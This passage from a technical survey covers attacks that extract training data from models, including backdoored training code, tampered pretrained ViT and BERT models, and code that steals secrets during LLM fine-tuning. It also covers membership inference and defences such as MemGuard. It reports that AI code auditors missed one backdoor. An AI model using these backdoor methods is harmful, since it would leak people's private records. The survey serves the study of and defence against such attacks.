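Classifiers with two classes lost less accuracy than those with many. The largest loss among the image models was 3.72 percentage points, from using capacity abuse to hide 44 faces in a model trained to recognise 530 individuals from FaceScrub.

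Capacity abuse also worked on linear text models, which are much less flexible than neural networks. Song and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions, because with 130,000 or more possible words, a synthetic document rarely falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Adding 33,000 synthetic documents to the newsgroup data hid the first 100 words of each of 79 posts. At least 95% of the decoded words were correct, and accuracy fell by less than one point. On IMDB, 75,000 synthetic reviews hid 44 real ones and lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.2 points.

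Those results assume the attacker knows the model's vocabulary. With a public list of 67,000 words instead, the newsgroup attack still recovered good text, although the SVM lost up to 2.5 points of accuracy. The IMDB attack still worked with 24,000 synthetic reviews, but with 36,000, fewer than half of the decoded words were right.

The countermeasures described so far don't stop capacity abuse. It doesn't depend on the low-order bits, and the parameter distribution looks ordinary because the model is trained in the ordinary way. MemGuard would not stop it either, because that defence leaves the predicted labels almost unchanged. Song and colleagues found that smaller networks memorised the synthetic inputs less well while classifying real images about as accurately, so a client could reduce the leak by choosing the smallest model that is accurate enough. An attentive client might also notice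 the longer training time. For the gender classifier, the synthetic images outnumbered the real ones three to one, which makes each pass over the data about four times as long.

The other option is to read the training code. Song and colleagues tell clients to demand to see it and understand what it does, but doubt that inspection is reliable. Legitimate code also generates extra training images, typically by flipping or distorting real ones, and the malicious version differs only in what it generates and how it labels it. Song and colleagues propose that a model should capture no more about its training data than its task requires, but leave open how to define or enforce this.

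### Copies that survive compression

Later attacks tried to store more data or make it harder to erase. In *Transpose Attack*, Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023) trained networks to do one task when run normally, from input to output, and a hidden task, reproducing training samples, when run backwards. They recovered tens of thousands of samples, at high enough quality to train new models, and also proposed a way to detect infected networks. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that retrieves training samples through ordinary queries. A particular pattern in the input acts as an index, and the model outputs the sample stored under it, whereas capacity abuse would extract the sample a few bits at a time.

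Kim and colleagues addressed the weakness of low-order bits with an attack called GradLock. It writes training images into some of the classifier's parameters before training starts, then keeps those parameters fixed while the rest of the network learns its task. The researchers hid 100 images of 64 × 64 pixels in each of several networks, trained on handwritten digits, everyday objects or celebrity faces. The recovered images were almost identical to the originals, and extraction took less than a second.

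Quantising the networks to 8 bits left the images easy to recognise. Deleting 30% of the parameters removed some of the colour but left the outlines and facial features. Further training added visible noise, but the faces were still identifiable.

GradLock uses a whole parameter for each colour value, so 100 images occupy about 1.2 million parameters. Kim and colleagues made room by giving the final layers of their networks 1,024 units each. The loss of accuracy was negligible with the default setting but exceeded 7 points in networks with several narrow final layers. They also compared the parameters of 30 honest and 30 infected networks and concluded that the differences were mostly within normal variation. This understates the difference for Imagenette, one of the three datasets, where the standard deviation of the parameters fell from 0.214 to 0.106. A client who had honest networks for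 comparison could notice that, though Kim and colleagues reply that clients rarely have enough of them. They also name an easy countermeasure, which is to shuffle the order of the parameters so that the attacker no longer knows where to look. Units within a layer can change places without affecting the predictions, provided that all their connections move with them.

Rahaman and colleagues made hidden data even more resistant to changes in the parameters, but they could store very little of it. They hid the training recipe, meaning settings such as the learning rate and batch size, rather than the training records. The malicious code sits in the runtime, the software that executes a model's calculations on the hardware, and encodes the recipe in 14 bits. It spreads each bit across 1,024 parameters, so that changes to individual parameters average out when the attacker reads the bit.

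Rahaman and colleagues recovered all 14 bits without error in all 57 runs, on five language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The bits also survived further training, pruning and erasure of the low-order bits. At this rate of about one bit per 1,000 parameters, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network would hold about 450 bits, roughly a twentieth of one greyscale photograph. A language model with 7 billion parameters could in principle hold about 7 million bits, enough for thousands of short documents, but they did not try to store anything that large.

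### Tampered pretrained models

Most organisations that use large models now download a pretrained one instead of training from scratch. They then fine-tune it, continuing its training on their own data for a particular task. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an attacker who controls only the downloaded parameters can steal this data, even when the training code has not been tampered with.

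Feng and Tramèr altered a few units in the network so that only a small fraction of inputs would activate each one. When a record activates a unit, the normal training update adds a scaled copy of the record to that unit's parameters. The same update switches the unit off, which protects the copy from later updates. They tested this on ViT, an image model, and BERT, a text model, and recovered dozens of fine-tuning records. The photographs were greyscale but recognisable, and the sentences were almost perfect apart from some stray words at the end.

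The attack reduced accuracy much more than the 2017 attacks did. The tampered ViT reached 82.6% test accuracy on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, against 95.0% for the original. Part of the drop came from giving up a third of the network's layers to make room for the attack. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could make up for it by tampering with a larger model. They also reported only the runs where fine-tuning didn't break down, on the grounds that a victim would try again with other settings. This is plausible, but a client who compared the tampered model with a well-known alternative would have a good reason to choose the alternative.

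Two further attacks require only querying the trained model. In the first, the attacker prepares the model for a particular record beforehand, and can then tell with 100% accuracy whether that record was in the fine-tuning data. In the second, the attacker recovered a training image from a small network with fewer than 10,000 queries, but had to be able to submit arbitrary numbers as inputs. Feng and Tramèr did not extend the second attack to ViT or BERT.

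The membership result matters for differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of trained models. The limit is expressed as a number called epsilon, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Developers had often accepted values above 8 because they expected real leakage to be far below the limit. Feng and Tramèr tampered with an image network and then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD, the standard differentially private training method. An attacker who saw only the final model's outputs came close to the limit, so the guarantee held but left little of the safety margin developers had counted on.

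A different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), used tampered models to make membership inference much more precise, and found that the method worked on most common kinds of pretrained image and language model. It recommends that publishers provide checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the file they were computed from. A checksum would expose a modified copy uploaded under a famous model's name. It can't help if the original publisher is the attacker, so the paper also recommends that users validate downloaded models at least as carefully as the rest of their training process.

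### Stealing passwords and keys from fine-tuning data

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, came with code that the user must run to load them. The researchers hid an attack in such code. In their scenario, the victim fine-tunes the model on a machine with no network connection and later offers it to the public as a chatbot or similar service. The attacker can only send it queries.

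Earlier attacks on fine-tuning data captured records indiscriminately, or captured text that followed a particular phrase. This attack searches for specific kinds of secret, such as access keys, phone numbers and identity numbers, and makes the model memorise them. These secrets are hard to capture because they look random and may appear only once. The attack also adds a check code to each stored secret, so the attacker can tell a genuine secret from one the model made up.

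Li and colleagues planted invented secrets in three datasets, where the secrets made up about 0.37% of the text. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and counted a secret as stolen only if every character and the check code were correct.

| Task | Secrets recovered | Task score, normal fine-tuning | Task score, with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 98.4% | 0.622 | 0.616 |
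| Answering medical questions | 100% | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Summarising emails | 99.1% | 0.241 | 0.234 |

On three other open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets in every test, and the change in task score ranged from −6.0% to +1.8%. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, the recovery rate fell to 67% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 85% for one with 8 billion. Recovery depended more on the number of secrets than on their length.

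Because the secrets were planted, these recovery rates measure memorisation rather than the attack's ability to find real secrets. Li and colleagues tested that ability on emails from Enron. The code found about 99% of the sensitive items, and between 84% and 88% of what it flagged was sensitive.

### Would anyone notice?

Kim and colleagues asked 30 final-year software students with limited knowledge of deep learning to train a face-recognition model using code that contained GradLock. Five tried to inspect the code, and one identified the malicious part with the help of a language model that reviews code. According to the paper's abstract, 93.3% failed to detect it, which doesn't match one success in 30. Professionals might do better, but the study reflects how people with a deadline use code that seems to work.

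Automated tools also failed to detect Li and colleagues' attack. Four programs that scan code for security problems raised no alerts. Li and colleagues then had two AI models audit the code, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither identified the theft. The audits described the suspicious parts as unusual engineering or data maintenance. Li and colleagues concede that a person who traced the data through the code by hand might find the attack.

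Five malware scanners also missed Rahaman and colleagues' malicious runtime module. They note that this is weak evidence of stealth, because none of the scanners' public rules covers this type of attack. A detector based on the model's internal activity and timing did no better than chance. Rahaman and colleagues recommend verifying where each runtime extension comes from, limiting what data it can read and change, and repeating a sample of training steps on an independent system to see whether the results match.

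One sign of the fine-tuning attack is that it made training 13.8% slower. The reported loss looked normal, but Li and colleagues expect that the size of the updates in each layer might reveal the attack, and they urge developers to monitor it. Their most direct advice is that developers should, by default, refuse to run code that comes with a model. They also call for limits on custom code that can alter gradients.

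Li and colleagues also tested DP-SGD, with an epsilon of 4. It reduced the recovery rate to zero, but when the model had to learn a new skill, it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They add that malicious code running inside the training process could detect DP-SGD and switch it off.

Li and colleagues also recommend removing credentials from the data before training. This works even if nobody finds the malicious code, because a key that never enters the training set can't leak from the model. It is less useful to a hospital, whose model may need to learn from the sensitive details themselves.

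## Membership inference and the first defences, 2017 to 2018

Models can leak information about their training data even when nobody has tampered with the training code. Shokri and colleagues showed this with the first membership inference attack on machine-learning models, in which the attacker has only a record and the target model's confidence vector for it. Members of the training set usually get more confident predictions than non-members, but the attacker doesn't know what level of confidence indicates membership, because a probability of 0.9 might be typical of members in one model and of non-members in another. Shokri and colleagues solved this by training shadow models, whose members the attacker knows.

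### The shadow-model attack

The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data and splits them at random into a training half and a held-back half. The attacker repeats the split for each shadow model.
2. The attacker trains a shadow model on each training half, using the same type of model and training algorithm as the target. If the target runs on a commercial service that hides these details, the attacker trains the shadow models on that service.
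3. The attacker queries each shadow model with both halves of its data, and labels the confidence vectors "in" for the training half and "out" for the held-back half.
4. The attacker sorts these vectors by the true class of the record and trains one attack classifier per class to tell "in" from "out".
5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes the confidence vector to the attack classifier for that record's class.

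Suppose the shadow models give pneumonia patients from their training halves a probability of about 0.97 for pneumonia, and held-back pneumonia patients about 0.75. If the target model gives another pneumonia record 0.96, the attack classifier labels that record as part of the target's training data. The dividing line may differ for other diseases, so the attack uses a separate classifier for each class.

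An attacker without similar data can produce some by querying the target. The attacker starts with a random record and repeatedly changes some of its features, keeping a change only if the target's probability for a chosen class does not fall. Once that probability is high enough, the record can serve as shadow data. In the experiments, each synthetic record took 156 queries on average. A method that takes less work draws each feature independently, according to how common its values are in the population.

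### Shoppers, patients and phone users

Three of the datasets became standard in later work on defences. Purchase records which of 600 products each shopper bought. Shokri and colleagues clustered its 197,324 records into groups with similar habits, and the classifier predicted the group. Texas covers 67,330 hospital stays, each described by 6,170 yes-or-no features such as diagnoses and causes of injury, and the classifier predicted which of the 100 most common procedures the patient had. Location records the areas and kinds of place that 5,010 Foursquare users in Bangkok visited, with the users again clustered into groups.

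The table gives results in percent, and the gap in percentage points, for models that Google's prediction service trained. Blind guessing would give a precision of 50%.

| Dataset | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 2 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 0.6 | 50.3 |
| MNIST | 10 | 98.4 | 92.8 | 5.6 | 51.7 |
| Purchase | 2 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 1.5 | 50.5 |
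| Purchase | 10 | 99.9 | 86.6 | 13.3 | 55.0 |
| Purchase | 20 | 100.0 | 78.1 | 21.9 | 59.0 |
| Purchase | 50 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 30.7 | 86.0 |
| Purchase | 100 | 99.9 | 65.9 | 34.0 | 93.5 |
| Location | 30 | 100.0 | 67.3 | 32.7 | 67.8 |
| Texas | 100 | 66.8 | 51.7 | 15.1 | 65.7 |

On the Purchase dataset with 100 classes (Purchase100), the attack found 99.4% of the members with 93.5% precision, which gives an attack accuracy of about 96%. On the hospital data the average was much lower, but precision exceeded 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures.

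The attack also worked with poor shadow data. With synthetic Purchase100 records drawn feature by feature, precision fell to 79.5%, but the attack found almost every member. With records synthesised by querying the target, precision was 89.6%, but the attack found only 52.6% of members. It did worst on groups that made up less than 0.6% of the training set, because the target was trained on too few examples to make confident predictions for any record in them.

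These target models were poor classifiers. The Purchase100 model misclassified a third of new shoppers, and a careful developer might not have released it. But Google's service did not let customers change any settings, so they could not reduce the overfitting themselves, and nobody warned them about the leak.

### Cheaper attacks

Training dozens of shadow models on a paid service costs money. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used only one, and replaced the separate attack classifiers with a single classifier that uses only the three highest probabilities in the confidence vector. Against a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this attack had 95% precision and 95% recall (the share of members found). The original method, with ten shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, had 95% precision and 94% recall.

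The shadow model didn't need data similar to the target's training data. Salem and colleagues trained one on newsgroup posts, used it to attack the CIFAR-100 network, and got 94% precision and 93% recall. The attack sorts the three highest probabilities, so the classes they belong to don't matter. In both models, members' probabilities cluster in one region and non-members' in another, and the same boundary separates them. The attack did not transfer between datasets without clear clusters.

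They also tried an attack that uses no shadow model and guesses "member" whenever the target model's highest output probability passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker queries the target with random inputs, such as images of random pixels, and treats these as non-members. Setting it so that only 10% of the random inputs passed worked well on most datasets, with somewhat lower precision than the shadow-model attacks.

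Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, used the loss instead. Their attacker knows the record's correct label and the model's average training loss $L_S$, which developers often publish, and guesses "member" if

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \le L_S$$

For example, suppose the average training loss is 0.10. The attacker guesses "member" if the model gives a record's correct label a probability of at least $e^{-0.10}$, or about 0.90. The pneumonia patient's correct label has a probability of 0.66, which gives a loss of 0.42, so the attacker guesses "non-member".

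The loss-threshold attack takes a single query per record. Yeom and colleagues compared its precision with the published figures for the shadow-model attack: 50.5% against 51.7% on MNIST, 69.4% against 72–74% on CIFAR-10, and 87.4% against more than 99% on CIFAR-100. Both attacks found over 99% of the members. Most of what the shadow models detected was therefore lower loss on training records, although on CIFAR-100 they clearly detected something more.

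### Calling every mistake a non-member

An even simpler attack, which needs no confidence scores, follows from the same analysis. The attacker guesses "member" if the model predicts the record's label correctly and "non-member" if it doesn't.

Let $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ be the model's training and test accuracy. The attacker is right about a member when the model classifies it correctly, which happens with probability $a_{\text{train}}$. The attacker is right about a non-member when the model gets it wrong, which happens with probability $1 - a_{\text{test}}$. Half of the test records are members, so

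$$\text{attack accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - a_{\text{test}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}})$$

The attack's accuracy is one half plus half the generalisation gap. The earlier model, which has a gap of 14 points, labels 990 of 1,000 members and 850 of 1,000 non-members correctly. The attacker is therefore right about 990 members and the 150 non-members the model mislabels, or 1,140 of 2,000 records, which is 57%.

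Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version for any loss that never exceeds some number $B$. An attacker who guesses "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example, has an advantage over blind guessing equal to the gap in average loss between non-members and members, divided by $B$. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0, this becomes the misclassification attack, whose advantage is exactly the accuracy gap.

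Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, ran the attack on a Texas classifier with 81.0% training accuracy and 52.3% test accuracy. The attack scored 64.4%, as the formula predicts. A neural network built for membership inference had scored 63.0%.

Any model with a gap between training and test accuracy therefore leaks at least this much to anyone who can see its predicted labels. But the attack is a poor way to identify particular people, because it wrongly flags as a member every non-member that the model classifies correctly. In the example, it flags 850 of the 1,000 non-members. If only 10% of the candidates were members, about 11% of the people flagged would actually be members.

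### Blaming overfitting

These results suggested that membership leaks because models overfit, and that whatever reduces overfitting also protects privacy. Salem and colleagues found that their attack did little better than guessing on census data, where training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 2 points, but was almost perfect on CIFAR-100, where the gap was 78 points. When they trained the same model for longer, the attack improved. Shokri and colleagues concluded hopefully that privacy and machine-learning research have similar goals here, even though protecting privacy usually reduces accuracy.

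They also found that a larger gap between training and test accuracy does not always mean a larger leak. On the Purchase100 data, two models trained by Amazon's service had gaps of 47 and 50 points, while one trained by Google's had a gap of 34. Yet the attack's median precision across classes was 74% and 84% on Amazon's models and 94% on Google's. They concluded that a model's structure and type also matter. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for a leak but not necessary. In their proof, malicious training code adds synthetic inputs with secret labels for each record, much as in capacity abuse. In experiments, this gave the attacker an advantage above 0.9 on MNIST with a gap of under 2 points.

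For honest training, though, the obvious problem to address was overfitting, and the usual remedy is regularisation. L2 regularisation is the penalty on large parameters already mentioned, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of their squares. It discourages the model from fitting one odd record exactly, because doing so often requires large parameters.

Shokri and colleagues compared it with four ways of returning less information in the confidence vector. One is to raise the softmax temperature, dividing every logit by a constant $t$ before converting it to a probability. With $t$ = 20, the probabilities in the chest-complaint example change from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the predicted label stays the same. The table gives accuracies in percent.

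| Defence | Purchase100: model | Purchase100: attack | Texas: model | Texas: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 92 | 55 | 83 |
| Return the three highest probabilities | 66 | 92 | 55 | 83 |
| Round probabilities to one decimal place | 66 | 89 | 55 | 81 |
| Temperature of 20 | 66 | 84 | 55 | 76 |
| Return only the predicted label | 66 | 66 | 55 | 73 |
| L2, moderate ($\lambda$ = 0.001) | 72 | 77 | 56 | 66 |
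| L2, strong ($\lambda$ = 0.01 and 0.005) | 63 | 53 | 35 | 52 |

Cutting or rounding the vector achieved almost nothing. Raising the temperature did little more, because it flattens every record's probabilities alike and members still tend to have the higher ones. Returning only the label helped most of the four, but the attack still beat guessing. Shokri and colleagues attributed this to members and non-members receiving different wrong labels. The misclassification formula gives a simpler explanation. If the two models had fitted their training records perfectly, the formula would predict attack accuracies of 67% and 72.5% from their test accuracies alone, close to the measured 66% and 73%.

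Moderate L2 regularisation made the models both more accurate and less vulnerable to membership inference. Only strong regularisation brought the attack's accuracy near 50%, and on the hospital data it lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points.

Salem and colleagues tested dropout at a rate of one half against an attacker who knew about the defence and also used it in the shadow model. On CIFAR-100, the attack's precision fell from 95% to 61% and its recall from 95% to 60%, while the model's accuracy fell only from 22% to 21%. A model with such low accuracy is a weak test of a defence, but dropout also worked on more useful models. On Purchase with 50 classes, it raised accuracy from 72% to 83%. It did not help the newsgroup classifier.

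They proposed model stacking for models other than neural networks. A neural network and a random forest each make a prediction, and a logistic regression model combines the two confidence vectors into the final answer. The owner trains the three models on separate parts of the data, so no record influences more than one of them. This lowered the attack's precision and recall on the newsgroup data by 28%, but it reduced accuracy more than dropout did on several datasets. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021) points out that each model has less data to learn from, and that the neural network or the forest may still be overconfident about its own training records and pass that signal on to the final model.

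### Adversarial regularisation

Dropout and L2 regularisation reduce overfitting in general and limit membership inference only as a side effect. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, made the attack itself the penalty. They train the classifier $f$ together with an attack network $h$, which receives a record, its label and the classifier's confidence vector, and returns the probability that the record is a member. The classifier tries to predict labels well while leaving $h$ unable to tell members from non-members:

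$$\min_f \Big( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h G_{f,D,D'}(h) \Big)$$

$L_D(f)$ is the average loss on the training set $D$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to privacy. $G$ measures the attack's success on the training set and on a reference set $D'$ of similar records that the classifier does not train on:

$$G_{f,D,D'}(h) = \frac{1}{2|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log h(x, y, f(x)) + \frac{1}{2|D'|}\sum_{(x',y') \in D'} \log\big(1 - h(x', y', f(x'))\big)$$

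If $h$ gives every member 0.9 and every reference record 0.2, then $G$ is half the sum of log 0.9 and log 0.8, or about −0.16. If the classifier's outputs look the same for both sets, $h$ can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, and $G$ falls to log 0.5, or about −0.69. With $\lambda$ = 3, the value used for Purchase100, that drop lowers the classifier's objective by about 1.6, so the objective can improve even if predictions on the training records get somewhat worse.

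Training alternates between the two networks. In each round, $h$ takes several training steps to better distinguish training records from reference records. The classifier then takes one step on a fresh batch of training records to reduce its loss plus $\lambda \log h(x, y, f(x))$. Over time, its confidence on training records becomes similar to its confidence on records it has never trained on.

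Nasr and colleagues claimed that the defence cut attack accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6% on Purchase100 and from 63% to 51.0% on Texas100 (the Texas data with its 100 procedures), while lowering test accuracy by 3.6 and 4.4 points respectively. On Purchase100, L2 regularisation strong enough to give similar protection reduced test accuracy to 32.1%, compared with 76.5% for their defence. A milder L2 penalty raised test accuracy slightly, to 81.3%, and reduced attack accuracy to 60%.

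They argued that no attacker could beat the one the defender had already trained against. This follows mathematically only if $h$ is the strongest possible attack. In the experiments, $h$ was a neural network of a particular design, and their own figures show that it was not the strongest attack. The last column of the table applies the misclassification formula to the accuracies they report, with all values in percent.

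| Model | Training / test accuracy | Reported attack accuracy | Misclassification attack, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, undefended | 100 / 80.1 | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| Purchase100, defended | 92.2 / 76.5 | 51.6 | 57.9 |
| Texas100, undefended | 81.6 / 51.9 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Texas100, defended | 55.0 / 47.5 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (AlexNet), undefended | 99.0 / 44.7 | 53.2 | 77.2 |
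| CIFAR-100 (AlexNet), defended | 66.3 / 43.6 | 50.7 | 61.4 |

The AlexNet rows are the most striking because, before any defence, the neural-network attack barely beat chance, while an attacker could have reached 77% accuracy by guessing that an example was a member whenever the model classified it correctly. The measure may partly explain this. Nasr and colleagues averaged the probability that $h$ gave to the correct membership label, instead of counting correct guesses. An attack that gave every member a 0.52 probability of membership and every non-member 0.48 would score 52%, although it separated them perfectly.

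The defence reduced leakage, with the gap shrinking in every case, but by much less than claimed. Song and Mittal later reached attack accuracies of 59.5% on Purchase100 and 58.6% on Texas100 against defended models, about the same as against undefended models whose training they had stopped early. The defence also needs reference data. The Purchase100 experiment set aside 20,000 records for this purpose, as many as were in the training set, and the reported attack accuracy rose to 59.2% when only 1,000 were used.

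### How well the gap predicts leakage

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) largely confirms that a larger gap means more leakage. Across datasets, model designs and training algorithms, it found that most attacks become more accurate as the gap grows.

Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, ran the most controlled test. They trained more than 1,000 image classifiers of the same design on the same CIFAR photographs, varying only the training method, and measured the share of members that a strong modern attack could identify while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. The gap between training and test accuracy predicted this share better than test accuracy did, but the share still differed by up to ten times between models with the same gap. Among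 those models, the ones with higher test accuracy tended to leak more.

The results for data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) show that the attack tended to identify fewer members when the gap was smaller, but not always. Without augmentation, the gap was 23 points and the attack identified 19.6% of members. With every technique combined, the gap was 6 points and the attack identified 0.18%. Mirroring the images alone gave a gap of 26 points, larger than with no augmentation, but the attack identified only 4.5%.

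*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) proposes a different predictor of vulnerability, the ratio of test loss to training loss. Models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable, whatever the dataset or design. The paper suggests that differential privacy may be unnecessary for models that generalise this well. Jebreel and colleagues similarly argue that developers of production models avoid the overfitting on which the attacks depend.

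That argument covers attacks on ordinary predictions. Some services also return an explanation, such as a map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. *DeepLeak* (2026) attacked a CIFAR-100 model through seven kinds of explanation, before and after better training raised its test accuracy from 45% to 80%. For six of them, the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% changed by 1.2 points or less. For the seventh, GradCAM++, the share fell from 18.0% to 6.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the average drop of 0.2% the paper reports.

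The gap is also an average, and *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) links generalisation to average vulnerability and memorisation to worst-case vulnerability. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) calculates the gap for each record in linear regression. The gap shrinks in proportion as the dataset grows, and it is largest for records that have unusual features and are also hard to predict. This fits a finding by Khalil and colleagues, cited in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), that the vulnerable records in well-generalised models are often atypical of their class.

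## MemGuard, 2019: adversarial noise on the confidence vector

Regularisation and the other early defences change how the owner trains the model. This can alter its predictions in ways nobody can bound in advance, and the owner has to retrain any model already in use. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) leaves the trained model alone and changes only its answers. When someone submits a record, MemGuard may add noise to the confidence vector before returning it. The noise never changes the predicted label, and its average size stays within a limit the owner sets.

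### Attackers who rely on classifiers

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels, for instance, can make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers had mostly treated this as a danger to people who depend on classifiers, but a membership inference attacker depends on one too. The attacker's classifier takes a confidence vector and returns "member" or "non-member", so whoever controls the vector can try to mislead the classifier.

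*Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) applies the same reasoning to anyone who uses machine learning to infer private facts from visible data, such as political views from page likes or the author of an anonymous text from its style. Jia and Gong's earlier defence, AttriGuard, protects people whose app ratings on Google Play reveal the city they live in. The defender trains a classifier to predict the city and, for each possible city, finds a small change to the person's ratings that makes the classifier predict it. The defender then picks one change at random, with probabilities that bring the predictions as close to random guessing as the limit on changes allows. Changing at most four ratings per person on average cut the accuracy of several attacks, including attacks adapted to the defence, by 75%.

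MemGuard also works in two phases, a search for noise followed by a random choice. But a confidence vector is harder to alter than a list of ratings, because its entries must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the same label must keep the highest score. Existing methods for making adversarial examples did not account for these conditions.

### The defender's problem

The attacker can submit records and see the confidence vectors, but not the parameters. The attacker then trains an attack classifier, for example on the outputs of a shadow model. Jia and colleagues assume the attacker knows how MemGuard works, including its settings and random number generator. The defender doesn't know which of many possible classifiers the attacker will use.

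The defender therefore trains a stand-in, the defence classifier $g$, which takes a confidence vector and returns the probability that the record is a member. Training it requires the model's outputs for members, which the defender has, and for non-members, which can come from held-back records. A defender with no spare records can make non-members by copying training records and giving each feature a 0.1 probability of being replaced by a random value. On the Location data, this worked about as well as using real non-members.

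Suppose $g$ gives a record a 0.9 probability of membership. The defender could add noise that makes $g$ wrong, for example by lowering the score to 0.1, but an attacker who knew this would simply reverse every guess. Noise that made $g$ answer "member" for every record would avoid this problem, but some vectors would need more noise than the owner can accept. Jia and colleagues therefore aim for an average score of 0.5, which favours neither answer. They write the problem as

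$$\min_{\mathcal M}\ \big|\,E_{\mathcal M}[g(s+n)] - 0.5\,\big|$$

subject to

$$\arg\max_j (s_j+n_j) = \arg\max_j s_j, \qquad E_{\mathcal M}\big[\lVert n\rVert_1\big] \le \epsilon, \qquad s_j+n_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j (s_j+n_j) = 1$$

$s$ is the true confidence vector, $n$ is the noise and $\mathcal M$ is the random rule that chooses the noise. $E_{\mathcal M}$ is the average over its random choices. The first constraint keeps the predicted label the same. Jia and colleagues require this because changing even 1% of labels may be intolerable in finance or healthcare. The last two constraints ensure that the noisy vector is still a list of probabilities.

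The second constraint limits the distortion, $\lVert n\rVert_1$, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the entries. Moving 0.10 of probability from pneumonia to asthma changes two entries by 0.10 each, so the distortion is 0.20. Distortion is always twice the probability moved, so it can't exceed 2. The owner's budget, $\epsilon$, is unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy.

The rule could choose among infinitely many noise vectors, so Jia and colleagues simplify the problem. If the true vector already scores 0.5, MemGuard adds no noise. Otherwise, they divide the possible noise vectors into those that bring the score to 0.5 and those that don't, and keep only the smallest from each group. The smallest in the first group is $r$, and the smallest in the second is zero. MemGuard then returns either the true vector $s$ or the noisy vector $s + r$. Phase I finds $r$, and Phase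 II sets how often MemGuard adds it. The result only approximates the best solution to the original problem.

### Phase I: finding the noise

Suppose the classifier for chest complaints gives a patient 0.90 for pneumonia, 0.07 for bronchitis and 0.03 for asthma, and $g$ scores this vector 0.9. If the defender changed the probabilities directly, some might become negative or the total might no longer be 1. MemGuard changes the logits instead, because the softmax function turns any list of logits into valid probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits and $e$ the change to it, the noisy vector is $\text{softmax}(z+e)$. The search looks for the $e$ that minimises

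$$L = \big|h(\text{softmax}(z+e))\big| + c_2 \max\!\Big(0,\ \max_{j\neq l}(z_j+e_j) - (z_l+e_l)\Big) + c_3\,\big\lVert \text{softmax}(z+e) - \text{softmax}(z)\big\rVert_1$$

The first term uses $h$, the raw score that the defence classifier $g$ converts into a probability. Since $h$ is 0 when $g$ outputs 0.5, this term pushes the output towards 0.5. The second term is zero while $l$, the label the model originally predicted, has the largest logit, and positive once another label's logit exceeds it. If the search lowered the logit for pneumonia to 1.2 and raised the one for bronchitis to 1.5, the term would add 0.3 times $c_2$. The third term is the distortion.

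The search uses gradient descent to adjust $e$ while both networks stay fixed. It starts with $e$ at zero and takes steps of length 0.1. A round ends successfully as soon as the predicted label is the original one and $h$ has changed sign. The steps are small, so a score that has just crossed zero is still close to zero.

In the example, logits of 3.40, 0.85 and 0 produce the original probabilities. The search might arrive at $e$ = (−1.52, 0.42, 1.10), which it needs at least 20 steps to reach. Adding $e$ to the logits gives 1.88, 1.27 and 1.10, which the softmax function turns into probabilities of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.23. The prediction is still pneumonia, and the distortion is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.80.

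This noise may be larger than necessary, so the search saves it and starts again from zero with $c_3$ multiplied by ten, which puts more weight on keeping the distortion small. It repeats this until a round takes 300 steps without success, then returns the last noise it saved. Jia and colleagues start $c_3$ at 0.1 and fix $c_2$ at 10, although values of $c_2$ from 0.1 to 100 gave almost the same protection.

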